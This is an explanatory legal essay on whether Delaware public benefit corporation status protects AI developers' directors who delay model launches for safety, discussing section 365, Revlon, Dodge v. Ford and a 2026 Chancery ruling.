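# Benefit-corporation status as legal protection for AI company directors who put safety before profit

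## What a public benefit corporation is and which AI developers became one

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit and whose directors must weigh that benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. Most American states offer the form, under this name or as the "benefit corporation". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been a PBC since 2021, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, turned its for-profit arm into one in October 2025. A few other AI developers have also used the form.

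These companies need enormous sums from investors, so it is a little odd that they chose a form that weakens investors' claim on the board. One explanation is that the form protects directors. A board that holds back a finished model because it looks dangerous gives up revenue, and shareholders who lose money as a result may sue. Their suit should be harder to win if the law already requires directors to weigh the public's interest. On this account, the founders chose the form so that nobody could punish directors for favouring safety. They may instead have chosen it so that somebody could stop or punish directors who neglect safety. One statute can serve both purposes, at least on paper, so it is hard to tell from the choice of form whether protection was the main reason.

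### Directors, shareholders and lawsuits

Shareholders own a company's stock and elect its directors. The directors form the board, which either runs the company or, more usually, hires and supervises the executives who do. The charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) is the founding document the company files with the state. A board can change policies and mission statements by itself, but generally needs a shareholder vote to change the charter.

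Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide carefully, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Frederick Alexander, who practised corporate law in Delaware for 26 years and helped to draft the state's PBC statute, summarises these duties in *The Public Benefit Corporation Guidebook* (2016) as managing prudently and unselfishly. He adds that under ordinary corporate law the goal is a financial return for shareholders.

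When directors breach these duties, the loss usually falls on the company, so the claim belongs to the company. But the directors control the company and are unlikely to sue themselves, so a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Any damages go to the company.

Such suits are hard to win because judges start from the business judgment rule. Clark and Babson (2012), in *How Benefit Corporations Are Redefining the Purpose of Business Corporations*, describe it as a rebuttable presumption that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Directors with a personal stake in the decision lose this presumption, but others mostly keep it, even when the decision turns out badly. The more the rule already protects directors who delay a launch, the less protection a new legal form could add.

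### What the form changes and what it leaves alone

Delaware's version matters most here because Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware companies. The first section of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter leaves a PBC under the state's ordinary corporation law except where the subchapter adds or changes something. So a PBC pays tax, issues shares, has an elected board and can raise money like any other company. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

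A PBC's charter must state in its heading that the company is a PBC and must identify one or more specific public benefits. Section 365(a) imposes a balancing duty on directors, who must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. Section 365(b) gives directors a safe harbor for these decisions. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of the objectives it set for the benefit, the standards it used to measure progress, and how well it did. It need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

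The statute defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. It expressly includes a "reduction of negative effects", so an AI developer whose public benefit is largely to avoid causing a disaster fits the definition easily.

Two features of Anthropic's governance don't come from the PBC statute, though people often credit them to the company's PBC status. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees generally elect a majority of the directors, and a special share that gives a company organised by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic as outside counsel, present the Trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit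 Trust* as the company's own supplement to the basic PBC form, built on a special class of stock.

Unlike a nonprofit, a PBC has shareholders and can pay them dividends, and its founders can sell their stock. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic does not have to file the yearly public documents that American nonprofits send to the tax authorities. Delaware forbids a nonprofit without stock from merging with a PBC. PBCs and nonprofits are easy to confuse in OpenAI's case because a nonprofit controls its PBC.

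A PBC also differs from a "B Corp", which is a company certified by the nonprofit B Lab. Companies complete a self-assessment and pay B Lab an annual fee to carry its logo, as Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* explains. B Lab requires them to meet a strict standard of social and environmental performance and to have a governance model that commits them to good corporate citizenship. PBC status can satisfy the governance requirement, but certification does not make a company a PBC. A company becomes a PBC by putting the required language in its charter, and no one assesses its conduct first.

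### How the form came about

Maryland enacted the first benefit corporation statute in April 2010. Six more states followed by the end of 2011, passing bills that William Clark, a Philadelphia lawyer, had drafted and B Lab had lobbied for.

Delaware mattered most to supporters of the benefit corporation because more than half of American public companies have their legal home there, but its lawyers initially opposed the idea. Alexander, who chaired the bar committee that recommends changes to the state's corporation law, recalls that its first reaction to B Lab was "far from positive". Members thought regulation was the better way to protect society from companies. They also worried that broader duties would give boards too much discretion and managers a tool to abuse in hostile takeovers. That second concern is fair and applies to AI companies too, because a rule that protects a director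 who delays a launch out of conscience may also protect one with worse reasons. The committee came to support the idea after the governor and the secretary of state encouraged it to look again and B Lab introduced committee members to interested entrepreneurs and investors. Delaware's statute took effect on August 1, 2013. By then, 20 jurisdictions had some version of the form, according to Clark and Babson (2013) in *Delaware Embraces Doing Business in a Responsible and Sustainable Way*.

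Delaware's law requires less than Clark's bills, under which a company must pursue a "general public benefit", measure its overall performance against an independent third-party standard, and publish a report every year. Delaware dropped the outside standard and the public report. Its law also requires each company to choose its own specific benefit, so the wording of the charter matters more there.

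Dropping PBC status has become easier as well. Justia's *Subchapter XV Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) preserves the headings of the older Delaware code, where section 363 covered special votes and appraisal rights. The special vote required a two-thirds majority of shareholders for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Appraisal rights let dissenting shareholders exchange their stock for cash at a fair price set by a court. Amendments in 2020 removed both and revised the sections on directors' duties and enforcement suits. A simple majority can now drop PBC status unless the charter requires more, and few charters do. Variant's *AI Governance*, a June 2026 essay from an investment fund, cites a study by Jens Dammann of all nineteen PBCs then trading on American markets, which found that only four required a heightened vote to weaken their stated mission.

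### Why its promoters thought directors needed it

In their 2013 white paper, *The Need and Rationale for the Benefit Corporation*, Clark and Larry Vranka, an adviser to companies, argue that existing legal forms do not accommodate companies with a social mission. Clark's article with Elizabeth Babson draws on the white paper and gives the legal argument at length.

Courts generally defer to directors on everyday business decisions, but directors must still be able to connect those decisions with shareholder value. For many good works that is easy. A company that gives to local charities, for example, can say that the goodwill eventually pays off. Other policies never pay off, and their supporters know it. Clark and Babson imagine a company that keeps turning down cheaper suppliers to support sustainable businesses. Over the years this may cost shareholders money, and if one of them sues,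 the outcome is "uncertain at best" for the directors. They think this uncertainty discourages boards from adopting such policies even before anyone sues.

Directors have less discretion when control of the company is at stake. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled for eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-advertising site craigslist, after the founders adopted a takeover defence to preserve the site's character as a community service. Once a board puts an ordinary company up for sale, it must seek the best price reasonably available (the Revlon rule). Clark and Babson give the example of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which was sold to Unilever in 2000 although one of its founders would have preferred to keep it independent. An investor in a rival bid said the board felt it had no choice.

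This is an advocate's account, from the man who drafted the bills. Clark and Babson concede that courts will not question a rational judgment about how helping others eventually helps shareholders. The two real cases they cite both concern control of a company, whereas postponing a product for six months is an everyday board decision. Even by their account, the old law gave directors the most leeway in everyday decisions.

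The promoters also wanted to require directors to consider interests other than the shareholders', in addition to protecting directors who did so. By 2012, 33 states, though not Delaware, had "constituency statutes", which permit directors to consider employees, customers and communities. Clark and Babson found these too vague to rely on, since courts tended to fall back on the shareholders' interests anyway. They also objected that the statutes left directors free to ignore the other groups, and founders and investors who care about a mission often end up with a minority of the stock. The promoters therefore wanted a duty to consider those groups, and a right for shareholders to sue over it that would supply the "teeth". *Bill Clark and Lizzie Babson Article Published in William Mitchell Law Review* (2012), an announcement by Clark's law firm, Faegre Drinker, describes a board that has to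 consider social and environmental objectives and "is shielded from investor lawsuits".

Alexander, who had become B Lab's head of legal policy by the time he wrote his guidebook, emphasized trust more. Following the Oxford finance professor Colin Mayer, he argues that employees and customers know an ordinary company will keep its promises only while a contract requires it or while doing so is profitable. A company with wider duties can make promises that people believe. A founder could want that credibility even without fearing a lawsuit.

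### The AI developers that took it up

The form is rare even among AI companies. Idris, in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, found that only four of the 96 American startups in a database of generative AI companies were nonprofits or benefit corporations. Two of the largest developers, Google and Meta, are ordinary corporations. Founders have to choose to make a company a PBC, as those in each case below did.

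Anthropic has been a PBC since its founding in 2021. Inflection, a chatbot developer founded in 2022, also became a PBC and promised to improve "human well-being and productivity". Microsoft hired away its chief executive and most of its staff in 2024, and Variant calls what remained a shell.

Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes its stated purpose, which was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment". This is boilerplate that California's statute also uses to define a general public benefit. State records show that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, but the change went largely unnoticed until CNBC reported it the following year, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

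OpenAI became a PBC less directly. It began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm that capped investors' earnings. In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recounts, it proposed to convert that arm into a Delaware PBC and end the nonprofit's control over it. Former employees and several charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. By May 2025 OpenAI had given up on ending the nonprofit's control, and Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit's board would keep it, an arrangement that no other AI company with PBC status had. The arm became a PBC that October. Variant puts the nonprofit's stake in the PBC at around $130 billion.

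At least one newer developer is also a PBC. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, set up Thinking Machines Lab as one, eWeek reported in 2025. The company released its first model in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*).

Anthropic has changed the public benefit stated in its charter once. Willison quotes the charters, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. The 2021 version commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions keep the commitment but change the purpose to "the long term benefit of humanity". The 2026 registration statement describes the benefit in nearly the same terms.

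The newer wording probably suits a cautious board better, since a catastrophe in ten years is clearly relevant to humanity's long-term benefit but less clearly to its cultural improvement. Neither version mentions safety, so a cautious director would have to rely on the word "responsibly". A director who wanted to launch sooner could just as well cite the commitment next to it, to develop advanced AI.

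## What directors of an ordinary corporation risk when they delay a launch for safety

An ordinary corporation's charter seldom gives directors a public purpose to cite. Most Delaware charters state only that the company may carry on any lawful business. Suppose testers at an AI developer with such a charter find that its finished flagship model can guide an amateur through an attack on a hospital's computers. The board votes to delay the launch for six months while engineers work on safeguards. The company forgoes $10 billion of revenue, its stock falls, and a shareholder sues the directors over the lost money.

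### Why the suit would probably fail

This would be a derivative suit, which in Delaware is subject to the demand requirement. The shareholder must either ask the board to sue or state specific facts in the complaint showing that asking would have been futile. Shareholders rarely ask, because the board can refuse and courts usually respect the refusal as a business decision. To show futility, the shareholder must give reasons to doubt that at least half of the directors could consider the request impartially. A director is not considered impartial if they made money from the challenged decision or faced a substantial likelihood of having to pay damages for it.

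Many derivative suits end at this test. A director with a large stake in a rival developer might fail it, but most directors would pass because they gained nothing from the delay, and those who own stock in the company lost money along with the shareholder.

If this one continues, the judge applies the business judgment rule. An Illinois appeals court applied it very generously in *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a case about the Chicago Cubs baseball team, a Delaware company. William Shlensky, who owned two shares according to the Illinois state courts' website, wanted the Cubs to install lights for night games, which the other nineteen major league teams already played. The Cubs had lost money on baseball from 1961 to 1965, and Shlensky blamed poor attendance at their daytime games. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the stock, thought baseball was a "daytime sport" and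 worried about how night games would affect the neighbourhood. The complaint also said Wrigley had admitted that he was not interested in whether lights would make money.

The judges had to assume that these facts were true, but they still dismissed the case. They themselves suggested business reasons for the directors' decision. For example, a run-down neighbourhood might keep fans away or reduce the value of the ballpark. They did not decide whether Wrigley was right, a question they called "beyond our jurisdiction and ability". They held that a shareholder had to show something at least close to fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

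The AI developer's directors would find their decision easier to defend than Wrigley did, so long as their minutes connect the delay with the company's long-term value. If someone uses the model to help shut down a hospital, victims may sue, customers may leave and regulators may restrict the next release. A judge would ask only whether the board had informed itself and acted honestly, not whether it had weighed these dangers correctly.

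In *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al* (Laster, 2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery restated the aim that an ordinary board must pursue and dismissed a suit by a shareholder of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. McRitchie argued that because most of Meta's investors also own stock in many other companies, its directors should stop doing things that earn money for Meta but damage the wider economy. He cited press reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems and that the company had put growth first. Meta's board had pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but McRitchie replied that the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own stock in 2021.

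The judge ruled that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, and must seek to maximise its value over the long term. They may consider other people's interests as a means to that end. But he called it a caricature to say that directors must ignore the harm their company does, since a company that becomes a "pariah" will not create lasting value for its owners. He also wrote that directors cannot loyally break the law for profit, so a statute that requires more testing is sufficient reason for a board to delay a model.

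The shareholder would also struggle to prove a loss, as Shlensky did. His complaint counted the cost of installing lights but not of running them, and it never alleged that night games would leave the Cubs better off overall. Here, only part of the $10 billion in revenue would be profit, and some customers who have to wait six months will still buy. Suppose the delay would cost the company $3 billion in profit. If the directors believed that launching early carried a 5% chance of an accident costing the company $100 billion in damages and lost business, the expected loss from the accident would be $5 billion, so they would expect the delay to leave shareholders better off. A judge would not second-guess their 5% estimate.

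Even if a judge found the directors grossly negligent, perhaps because they skimmed the test results and kept no proper minutes, they would probably not have to pay damages. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies adopt a charter term that frees directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. This protection, called exculpation, does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, and it does not stop a judge from ordering a board to do something. But a judge who will not second-guess the board's reasons for waiting is very unlikely to order it to release a model.

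### Directors who openly put humanity first

Now suppose the directors instead record in the minutes that the delay will cost shareholders money the company will never recover, and that they have chosen it anyway for the sake of humanity.

Honest directors could well find themselves in this position, because a company bears only part of the harm it causes, and economists call the rest an externality. Laster gives the example of a factory that saves money by polluting while its neighbours suffer most of the damage. As shareholders, people can lose no more in an accident than the value of their stock. If the developer is worth $500 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that destroys it costs them $500 million on average, much less than the $3 billion they would gain from launching on time. Everybody else may find the same risk intolerable. But a board that delays the launch when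 those are the figures cannot truthfully say it is doing so for the shareholders.

Writing this down would weaken every defence the directors had. The business judgment rule presumes good faith, and exculpation does not cover bad faith. The directors in the Meta case relied on the exculpation term in their charter, but Laster said it would not have protected them if McRitchie had been right about whose interests they had to serve. He reasoned that directors who set out to pursue the wrong objective may be acting in bad faith. The same reasoning would apply to directors who set out to serve humanity at their shareholders' expense. The shareholder could probably also get past the demand requirement, because directors who face a serious prospect of paying damages cannot impartially decide whether the company should sue them.

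Henry Ford made the classic admission of this kind. In the year to July 1916 the Ford Motor Company earned nearly $60 million, and it held almost $54 million in cash and bonds. It had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, but Ford, who owned 58% of the stock, decided to stop them, expand the factories and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) quotes his published explanation that he wanted to employ more men and "to spread the benefits of this industrial system". John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company, asked the board in writing to distribute at least half of the cash surplus. When that failed, they sued to obtain a dividend and stop the expansion.

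Justice Ostrander (1919), writing for the court, held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose how to pursue that end, but may not replace it with another. The court ordered the company to pay a special dividend. If the company had immediately paid the full cost of its planned expansion, about $24 million, it would still have had nearly $30 million left.

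The court did not, however, block the expansion or the price cut. The price cut is the closest thing in the case to a delayed launch. By the court's estimate, the company gave up at least $48 million in a single year by lowering the price. Ostrander had no doubt that philanthropic feelings had influenced Ford's policy. But he reasoned that setting prices was the directors' job, that nobody could be sure how the larger business would turn out, and that "the judges are not business experts". The court ruled against Ford only on the spare cash, which he could not connect with any business plan.

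The men who ran craigslist were just as frank. Their site charged only for job notices in some cities and apartment listings in New York, as Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*, describes. Newmark had founded the site and Buckmaster was its chief executive. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004, and the two men owned the rest. When eBay launched a competing site in 2007, they responded with three measures:

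- a rights plan, or "poison pill", which kept eBay from buying more stock and from selling its stake as a single block;
- an offer of new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%;
- staggered board elections, which made it impossible for eBay to elect a director by itself.

They defended the rights plan as a way to protect the site's public-service culture from whoever might buy control after their deaths. Chandler, then the head of the Court of Chancery, cancelled the rights plan and the share issue but let the staggered elections stand. He wrote that he admired the wish to serve communities, but directors of a for-profit company must promote its value for the shareholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He also found that the culture was a pretext and that the two men had wanted to punish eBay for competing with them.

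The decision is weaker authority against a delayed launch than that sentence suggests. eBay never asked the court to make craigslist charge more for its listings. The directors had to prove that their rights plan was reasonable because it was a takeover defence, whereas the business judgment rule applies to a board that delays a product. Chandler also ruled more than two years after eBay sued, by which time a six-month delay would have been over.

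An article in *AUBLR Volume 2 Issue 1* points out that Ford and the craigslist directors both openly admitted that shareholder wealth was not their goal, and made no serious attempt to connect their decisions with it. They were also majority owners in a dispute with a minority, which probably hurt their case. Yet neither court ordered any director to pay damages. Wrigley won even though he had allegedly said much the same about profit, so an unguarded remark does not always lose the case. The judges came up with their own explanation for his decision, which is much harder to do when a board's minutes state plainly that shareholders will lose.

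A company lawyer would no doubt advise the directors to write better minutes, but the minutes would have to be true, or at least consistent with the directors' emails and testimony. In the craigslist case, the court heard nine live witnesses and received more than a thousand exhibits, and the judge did not believe the official reason. If the directors of an AI developer have spent years telling employees and the public that they would give up profit to prevent a catastrophe, plaintiffs can quote those statements against them.

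An ordinary corporation might be able to solve this through its charter. Laster suggested that founders who agreed with McRitchie could write a narrow statement of purpose, limit the directors' powers, or redirect their duties, and he cited the PBC statute as evidence that Delaware allows such terms. Alexander had written the opposite in his guidebook, that Delaware's statute does not authorise companies to rewrite fiduciary duties themselves. Laster did not need these suggestions to decide the case, so they do not bind later courts. Founders who want directors to speak freely therefore have a reason to prefer the PBC, which the legislature has expressly approved.

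### Refusing a buyer

Suppose instead that a rival offers to buy the developer for cash, for far more than the board's advisers think it is worth. The directors believe the rival would release the delayed model the next day.

The Revlon rule comes from a 1985 takeover fight over the cosmetics company Revlon. Its board was resisting Pantry Pride, a company controlled by the investor Ron Perelman, which raised its offer from $47.50 to $56.25 a share. The directors agreed to sell to a private equity firm, Forstmann Little, for $57.25 a share, and gave it terms that discouraged further bidding. In return, Forstmann promised to support the value of notes that Revlon had issued to its shareholders earlier in the fight and that had since fallen in price.

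In *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by protecting the noteholders. A board may consider other groups' interests if doing so benefits shareholders in some way. But once it decides to sell the company for cash, the shareholders have no future in the company, so the directors become "auctioneers charged with getting the best price".

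For the same reason, the AI developer's directors would lose the best argument they had when they delayed the model, which was that an accident would eventually hurt the shareholders. Shareholders who have sold for cash no longer have money at stake. If the board decides to sell and accepts the lower of two bids because that bidder promises more safety testing, it is favoring humanity over its shareholders, roughly as Revlon's board favored the noteholders.

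A board that never decides to sell is in a better position. Faegre Drinker's *Revlon Duties* (2022) explains that the Revlon rule applies to the sale of a company or a reorganisation that would break it up. An unwelcome bid alone does not trigger the rule. Laster recounts an earlier case in which the Court of Chancery let Airgas's directors keep a rights plan in place against an offer above the market price. They had investigated, and believed in good faith that the bid was too low given the company's long-term value. An AI developer's board could refuse a buyer on the same ground if it believed its company was worth more. Directors who think the price generous and object only to the bidder cannot honestly make that argument. If they use a rights plan to stop shareholders from selling, they must justify it under the test that the craigslist directors failed.

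Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the problem with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. In an interview for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), he imagines directors who thought Musk the wrong person to "police the public square". Gadinis thinks they would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing Musk's offer, because it was so far above what their advisers said the company was worth. He says a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this situation. His view of the duty is a little too strict if it means that a high enough bid always forces a sale, since the Airgas directors turned one down and won. But to refuse Musk, Twitter's directors would have had to believe, against their advisers' advice, that he was offering too little.

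A Delaware judge held in July 2026 that the Revlon rule does not bind the directors of a PBC, and the rule may come to matter less for directors of ordinary corporations too. In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, the Delaware lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026) describe a 2025 amendment to the state's corporation law that covers both kinds of corporation. It protects a transaction if disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. The judge in the July case said the amendment would almost certainly have protected the directors there, although he did not need to decide the point. It would be less help to a board that knowingly accepted a lower bid for humanity's sake, because a shareholder would argue that the board had not acted in good faith.

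### Whether the duty to shareholders is real

Very few courts have held directors liable for failing to maximise shareholder value, but Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, thinks the duty still matters. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), an article that Laster quotes, he argues that directors must make shareholders' welfare "their sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it. In an earlier article, he said he was puzzled by the public's shock whenever profit-seeking companies take dangerous shortcuts. Both articles call for stronger regulation to deal with the harm.

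Lynn Stout, who taught law at Cornell, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that the business judgment rule leaves directors free to pursue goals other than profit. She read *Dodge v. Ford* as an old Michigan case about a majority owner's treatment of minority shareholders, and thought the court could have decided it without its famous remarks about profit.

Strine and Stout are partly arguing about different things. Laster separates the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a judge applies to what they did. Strine has the stronger argument about what directors ought to do, at least in Delaware, where the craigslist and Meta decisions both support him. Stout is right that judges will seldom catch directors who do otherwise. A director who delays a launch for humanity's sake and gives a plausible business reason may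 breach the duty Strine describes without any court finding out.

*Freezing Out Ben & Jerry* (2010), by the law professors Antony Page and Robert Katz, concludes that corporate law did not require the sale of Ben & Jerry's to Unilever, which paid about $326 million for the company in 2000. People who think the law forces companies to abandon their missions often cite the sale, as Clark and Babson did. But Ben & Jerry's was a Vermont company, and Vermont had a constituency statute. The founders also held stock with extra votes, and a charitable foundation linked to the company could block a merger. Page and Katz thought the board could probably have refused Unilever and defended its refusal in court.

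No court ruled on the question, so the sale is better evidence of what directors feared than of what the law required. It is also limited evidence for either side of the argument about AI developers. Delaware had no such statute, so a board there in the same position would have had one less defence.

Directors who misunderstand their legal duties may launch a dangerous model on time even if nobody has threatened to sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who argue that companies drop their social commitments partly because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. The chapter also lists activist campaigns and director elections among the threats that shareholders can make, so directors who would easily win a lawsuit over a six-month delay may still lose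 their seats at the next annual meeting.

Fear of losing a suit over an ordinary delay is therefore a poor reason to give up the ordinary corporate form. A much better reason is wanting directors to be able to say openly that humanity comes before profit, or to turn down a high offer because of what the buyer would do with the technology.

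## What protection Delaware's statute gives directors

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law allows directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), under certain conditions, to put humanity ahead of profit in a particular decision and say so in the minutes. The Court of Chancery issued its first written decision on what PBC directors owe their shareholders in July 2026, almost thirteen years after the section took effect. Until then, lawyers had to guess how a judge would read it. By the time of the decision, nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had listed their stock or planned to, according to the law firm Weil.

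### The three subsections

Subsection (a) of the Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) provides that the board "shall" balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the stated public benefit. This duty is mandatory, but the board has wide discretion over how to carry it out. The subsection doesn't rank the three interests or specify how much profit a board should give up for, say, a safer hospital. Nor does it define who is materially affected. A student lender might materially affect only its borrowers, their families and its staff, while a company whose model can attack computer networks could affect almost anyone.

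Under subsection (b), directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct, so a hospital cannot sue the board for balancing badly. The subsection also gives directors a safe harbor. A decision that involves the balance satisfies their fiduciary duties to the shareholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This last condition is very easy to meet, because a decision that most sensible people think foolish still passes if one of them might approve it.

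Directors of young companies often own stock, so they gain personally when the board puts profit first and lose when it puts the public first. A shareholder could argue that this gives every director who owns stock a conflict of interest and takes them outside the safe harbor. Subsection (c) blocks that argument by providing that owning stock in the company is not by itself a conflict, unless it would also be one at an ordinary corporation. That exception might apply if a sale would pay the director's class of shares and leave another class with nothing.

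Exculpation does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. Delaware judges treat the deliberate neglect of a known duty as bad faith, and directors of a PBC can hardly deny knowing that they have a duty to balance. The damages rule in subsection (c) narrows this gap in protection. Provided there was no conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith for the purposes of exculpation or of section 145, which governs when a company may pay its directors' legal costs. A company can opt out of the damages rule in its charter.

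Both rules date from 2020. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2018) has the same subsections (a) and (b) as today but a much shorter (c). That version let a company put the damages rule in its charter and did not mention directors' stock. The amendments made the damages rule automatic. Anthropic became a PBC in 2021 and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in 2025, so the rule applies to both unless their charters reject it. The rule does little alone, because it only settles how an exculpation term applies, and the company must still adopt one. But it reduced the legal risk for directors who get the balance wrong, whether they neglect profit or the public.

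### A student lender runs out of time

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Nathan Cook, a judge of the Court of Chancery, took the facts from the shareholders' complaint, as a judge must when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

MPower Financing is a PBC that lends money to international students to study in the United States. Under the terms of its debts, it had to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025. In October 2024 it had hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling stock at more than $20 a share, but the effort failed. Eleven days before the deadline, two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered $15 million. The funds already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its stock, and Tilden Park had picked two of MPower's directors.

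The day before the deadline, the funds raised their offer to $20 million but asked for much more in return, including the right to convert their debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price they later raised to $2.25. MPower's last fundraising round, in July 2021, had valued the stock at $15.50 a share. The conversion would give the funds about 85% of the company and reduce everyone else's stake from 74.5% to 15%.

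The board approved the terms the next day but kept the right to look for other offers. Tilden Park's two directors did not vote. In February the board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no ties to the funds. MPower's outside lawyer and its chief executive both recommended a shareholder vote, while one of the Tilden Park directors opposed it. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian, and told Gordian to look for a deal that raised as much money with much less dilution. Other investors had nine days to study the company's records and make an offer.

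Some shareholders offered $20 million themselves, and Gordian turned them down. Shareholders who together owned more than half of the stock then wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. The committee approved the funds' deal on March 28 without holding a vote. The funds agreed to lend about $28 million and got the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers and the hiring or firing of managers.

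Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued the committee members for breaching their fiduciary duties and sued the funds for helping them. The shareholders complained mainly that Gordian had not searched hard enough and had never approached obvious candidates such as the lenders Sallie Mae and SoFi. On July 29, 2026, Cook dismissed the case and barred the shareholders from filing it again.

### What Cook decided

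This deal would have triggered the Revlon rule at an ordinary corporation because it handed over control. Like Laster, Cook separated the standard of conduct from the standard of review. He held that the Revlon rule, as an instruction to get the best price, does not bind the directors of a PBC because it contradicts subsection (a), which requires them to weigh other things too. Strine had predicted this in a 2014 article that Cook cites, and even the plaintiffs accepted that the rule would need some modification.

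Cook then held that the burden was on the plaintiffs to state facts suggesting that the directors fell outside the safe harbor, and this largely decided the case. The plaintiffs had already conceded that the committee members were disinterested. Cook reasoned that because PBC directors have three interests to balance, a plaintiff who calls them uninformed must address what they knew about all three. The complaint covered only the search for a better deal, which concerns the shareholders' money.

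The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had done no balancing, but they first said so in a brief, which cannot add facts to a complaint, and they offered nothing to support it. Cook pointed out that they could have asked for the company's records before suing. The safe harbor's last condition rules out decisions that no sensible person would approve. Cook compared such a decision to waste, meaning a deal in which the company gets "nothing whatsoever for what it gave", whereas MPower got cash that it badly needed.

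His wording leaves some doubt about how much a plaintiff must allege. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks his reasoning suggests that directors could defend themselves by showing that they had considered any one of the three interests, though it advises boards to consider and document all three. Another firm, Cooley, warns that minutes covering only the search for a better price would leave the safe harbor's protection open to challenge. Cooley's view is the more sensible one for a board to work from, because balancing requires more than one interest. Cooley also points out that MPower's directors won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance, although the record did not show that the committee had balanced anything.

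Cook did not decide how closely judges should examine a PBC's board when control of the company changes. At an ordinary corporation, they apply enhanced scrutiny, which is stricter than the business judgment rule and asks whether the directors pursued a reasonable end by reasonable means. Judges do this because a sale can tempt even honest people. For example, a chief executive may prefer the bidder who promises to keep them on. Cook thought that people at a PBC still face these temptations. He suggested that a judge might apply "PBC" enhanced scrutiny and ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He said that MPower's committee would almost certainly have passed such a test.

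It is unclear how enhanced scrutiny would fit with the safe harbor. If a decision meets the safe harbor's conditions, the directors have satisfied their duties, and a judge has nothing left to scrutinise. Enhanced scrutiny might therefore apply only to directors who fall outside the safe harbor, or it might be used to decide whether a decision was "informed", a term the statute does not define. Under the business judgment rule, directors are uninformed only if they were grossly negligent, which in Delaware means something close to reckless. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would be uninformed if they made an unreasonable effort to find out the facts. Cook described both views and said the plaintiffs lost under either. An AI developer's board that sells the company to a lower but safer bidder may have to litigate the question.

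Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a PBC's board should have "significant protection and flexibility" if it acts on good information, without conflicts and for a rational purpose. Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, was counsel to Anthropic for its stock market listing. They are probably right about the statute, but the case is weak evidence that it would protect a board that spends shareholders' money on safety. The case concerned a rescue financing, and nobody claimed that the committee had given up any money to help foreign students. Morrison Foerster found that the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. Cook did not need his ruling on the Revlon rule to dismiss the case, so that ruling does not bind later judges.

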